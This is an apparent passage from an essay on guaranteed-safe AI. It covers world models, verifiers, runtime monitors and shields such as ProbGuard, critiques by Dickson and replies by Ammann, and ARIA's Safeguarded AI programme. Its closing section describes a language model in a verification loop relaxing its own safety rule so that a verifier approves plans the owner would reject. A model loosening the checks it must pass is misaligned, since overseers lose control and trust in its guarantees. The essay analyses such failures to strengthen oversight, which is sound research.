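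*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest statement of this proposal. It argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss failures and because results hold only while conditions stay similar. For example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that estimate may stop holding if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

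Their alternative has three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier may instead prove only an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Suppose the specification allows the delivery robot at most a 0.1% chance of dropping a package on a worker during a shift. The robot carries packages past workers 200 times per shift, and in the model its gripper slips on at most one pass in a million. The verifier can then prove that the chance per shift is at most 0.02%. The proof is correct, but it relies on the model's slip rate. If a worn gripper actually slips once in 10,000 passes, the chance is about 2%, twenty times the permitted level.

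Engineers can write these models by hand for controlled settings, such as aircraft controllers. For very complex systems, Dalrymple and colleagues expect machines to do much of the modelling. For example, a language model could write the world model as a program. They rank world models from level 0 (no world model) to level 5 by how much safety each would provide. An opaque learned simulator is at level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. A program written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people check it.

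A safety guarantee is only as trustworthy as the assumptions of the model it rests on, so it helps if people can inspect that model. Many learned models make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations, and a reader who can see the rules may notice where they stop applying. The safety specification also has to be written using the model's predicates. Nobody can give the verifier the rule "never drop a package near a worker" if the model has no predicate for workers. If the learner invented its own predicates, someone first has to find out whether f1 or f12 means "worker nearby".

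Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model instead list a range of things a person might do, and that the verifier check that the specification holds for all of them.

### Screening actions with a learned model

Researchers have already built more modest systems in which a learned model monitors an agent and intervenes when it predicts trouble. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes one for agents that run on language models. Its motivating example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

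Experts first choose the predicates and define which states are unsafe. ProbGuard then turns recorded runs into sequences of symbolic states and counts how often each state follows another. In the example, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "robot in the kitchen, stove off" led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 17%. ProbGuard also adds a small constant to the count for every step the experts consider possible, so a possible step missing from the records does not get a probability of zero.

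While the robot works, the monitor computes the probability that it will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. Suppose the stove is on and the robot is in the hall. At each step, it returns to the kitchen with probability 0.6, stays in the hall with probability 0.3 and breaks the rule with probability 0.1. The chance that it breaks the rule before returning is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or 14%, so the chance that it stays safe is 86%. With a threshold of 90%, the monitor would intervene even though the robot hasn't broken the rule yet.

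On household tasks, prompting the agent again whenever the risk was too high reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. The strictest setting, which halts the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with re-prompting. In driving scenarios, ProbGuard warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms. These improvements are useful, but re-prompting left about a third of the unsafe behaviour, which is far from the guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind.

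ProbGuard estimates how risky the current situation is. A *shield* checks individual actions and blocks those the model rates as too dangerous. *Utilization and Synthesis of Symbolic World Models* (Hunt, 2024) uses a symbolic model to keep a reinforcement learning agent safe during training and use. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a phone. Its model predicts an action's effect in words, without drawing the next screen, and labels the action safe or unsafe before the agent carries it out.

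A shield's decisions depend heavily on how it treats uncertainty. The robot in the discussion of interval models had an estimated slip rate of 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 15.6%. If the rule allows a slip rate of at most 5% near workers, a shield that uses the estimate permits the pick, while a more cautious one that uses the highest rate compatible with the data blocks it. The robot would need about 2,050 picks with the same success rate before the cautious shield allowed the action, and it would have to make them where a slip does no harm.

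*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a cautious shield of this kind and proves that it keeps the true system safe with high confidence, even while the agent is still learning. In the experiments, shields based on single estimates could violate the safety rule. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield is so cautious at first that it classifies every action as unsafe and has to use a fallback rule. In most environments, the learned shield still had about as many violations over the whole of training as a shield with the true model.

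Good average accuracy may not be enough if the agent searches hard for actions that pass the safety check. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that optimisation can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, which is how planners encountered the error in the Goldminer model. According to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), shields built from learned models can provide provable safety if the model's accuracy has a formal guarantee.

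### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) mainly argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas safety depends on what happens in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof covered bugs in the program, but not the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

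Biology is a harder case. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to limit the risk that a machine for making DNA produces something harmful. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed measurements to start from. Google scientists' map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

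Dickson adds that a user cannot easily confirm that a machine matches the one described in the proof. A hidden defect or a change made after inspection could invalidate the guarantee.

The essay overstates what the proposal requires by treating its supporters as promising a failure rate of zero. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept upper limits on the probability of failure. A model can support such a limit without predicting everything that happens in a body, but it must include everything that could cause the harm in question. The disagreement on this point is hard to settle.

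### Can an imprecise model be enough?

Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model can be vague as long as it errs in the safe direction. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. To check whether a virus can infect people, Ammann proposes comparing every protein it encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no combination would let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect anyone. The test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, but that is an acceptable kind of error.

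Ammann calls such a model sound, meaning that it must include every outcome that could really occur, which is closer to what planning researchers call completeness. A model that is sound in the planning sense, such as SAM's, could also support a safety guarantee if a gatekeeper blocked every action the model does not allow. Actions missing from the model would then do no harm, provided that it is also safe for the robot to do nothing.

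It is hard to show that nothing is missing. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing method CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a test for whether a virus can enter cells would not cover. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds also objects that biologists do not know what much of human RNA does. A learned model has the same weakness in simpler settings. For example, SAM's guarantee would not cover a forklift that comes around a corner, because SAM's model assumes that only the robot's own actions change anything.

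Another reply is to choose settings that people understand well. Ammann considers electrical grids and supply chains suitable, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, gives an even narrower version of the DNA example. A safety board lists the permitted sequences, and the proof only has to show that the machine cannot make any others, so nobody needs to model a human body. The guarantee still depends on the board's judgement and the machine's physical security, but both are much easier to examine than the body's 36 trillion cells.

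A critic in the same discussion objects that supporters cite closed settings to argue that guarantees are feasible, but general-purpose AI to argue that they are necessary. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the method would make general AI systems safe. It is a weaker objection to Ammann's claim that securing infrastructure would limit the damage people or AI systems could do.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

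(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 1% and 100 steps, this is only 37%. For ε = 0.01%, it is 99%. But the formula provides no evidence for the value of ε. Showing that ε is below 0.01% with the kind of held-out test described earlier would take about 30,000 correct predictions in a row.

Shorter plans make each proof easier. In one design that Ammann describes, a capable controller runs the system while a simpler, more conservative one stands by. The verifier only has to show that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety after the next two steps. If the verifier cannot show this, the simpler controller takes over at once. This avoids long chains of predictions, but the system still relies on the model at every step, however long it runs.

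Monitoring during use can catch some of the remaining errors. As in the replanning loops described earlier, the system compares observations with predictions and switches to the conservative controller when they disagree. This works well for a temperature that slowly drifts away from its predicted range, but the switch comes too late if the first sign of an error is a collision.

A safety guarantee depends on assumptions, and monitoring can test some of them. The critic who objected to closed settings is therefore unconvincing in also arguing that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. But the argument does suggest that the name "guaranteed safe" is too strong, as another commenter who works on the approach admits.

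Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI system that could carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models are possible. The first argument is persuasive, but the second is weaker, because the proposal needs a model that people can check, and an AI system's knowledge of the world might be spread across a network that nobody can read.

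### Cheaper proofs and ARIA's change of course

Machine-checked proofs became far easier to produce in 2026, as AI systems took over much of the work of finding them. This helps the verifier, but a proof about the delivery robot that is found faster still relies on the same assumed slip rate. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) similarly argues that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to audit them carefully.

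In 2024, Dickson predicted that AI would help more with proving than with modelling. Language models have since become good at writing world models as code, and Ammann's reply to critics cites WorldCoder as early evidence of this. Models have therefore become easier to write too, but measuring how often a gripper slips still requires tests on a physical gripper.

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that grew out of Dalrymple's proposal. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

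ARIA has since cancelled the programme's plan to train specialised AI systems. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that they would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical applications and made cybersecurity the programme's first priority. In the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

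By early December 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. Existing projects on physical applications will run to completion. One of them models pharmaceutical supply chains and began with interviews of more than 80 professionals. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

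ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats, not to Dickson's objection. Still, the new focus is less exposed to that objection, because a program is already a system of symbols, so the gap between the model and what it represents is much smaller than for a warehouse. There is also a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Success in cybersecurity would be valuable, but it would be weak evidence that a learned model of a physical setting can support a guarantee.

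### Models that record where they are reliable

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, February 2026) addresses the model's accuracy more directly. It sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. The aim is a lasting world model that an agent can reuse for new tasks and that includes a measure of its own reliability.

Delgrange also uses the example of a package-delivery agent, in a warehouse with workers and other robots. The agent has trained mostly in the main corridor and has rarely used a certain shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because no forklift came through during the agent's few visits. An ordinary planner would take the shortcut. In Delgrange's design, the model would estimate its error separately for different parts of the warehouse, and the verifier would treat the shortcut as uncertified until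 the agent had better evidence.

The agenda has four parts:

- The agent's rewards come from a formal specification, such as "eventually deliver, and never collide".
- Verification continues during learning. The agent accepts a change to its behaviour only if the change is an improvement in every model that fits the data.
- The agent keeps updating its estimates of where the model is accurate, and plans less far ahead where they are poor.
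- In an unfamiliar situation, a language model writes a specification and a world model as a program. A verifier looks for violations, the language model revises the program, and the agent tries out the result and collects new data.

Estimating reliability is the part most relevant to Dickson's objection, and it is far from solved. Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the data do not change or that the agent has explored everything. The language model's programs may also be inconsistent, verification may be too slow for the loop's repeated revisions, and errors may grow as the model and specification drift.

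The loop also lets the language model change the standard it has to meet. When a corridor is blocked in Delgrange's example, the language model changes the specification as well as the world model. Replacing "deliver through the main corridor" with "deliver by any route" is harmless. But if the language model can relax "never collide", the verifier may approve a plan that the warehouse's owner would have rejected. A person would therefore need to approve changes to the safety rules.
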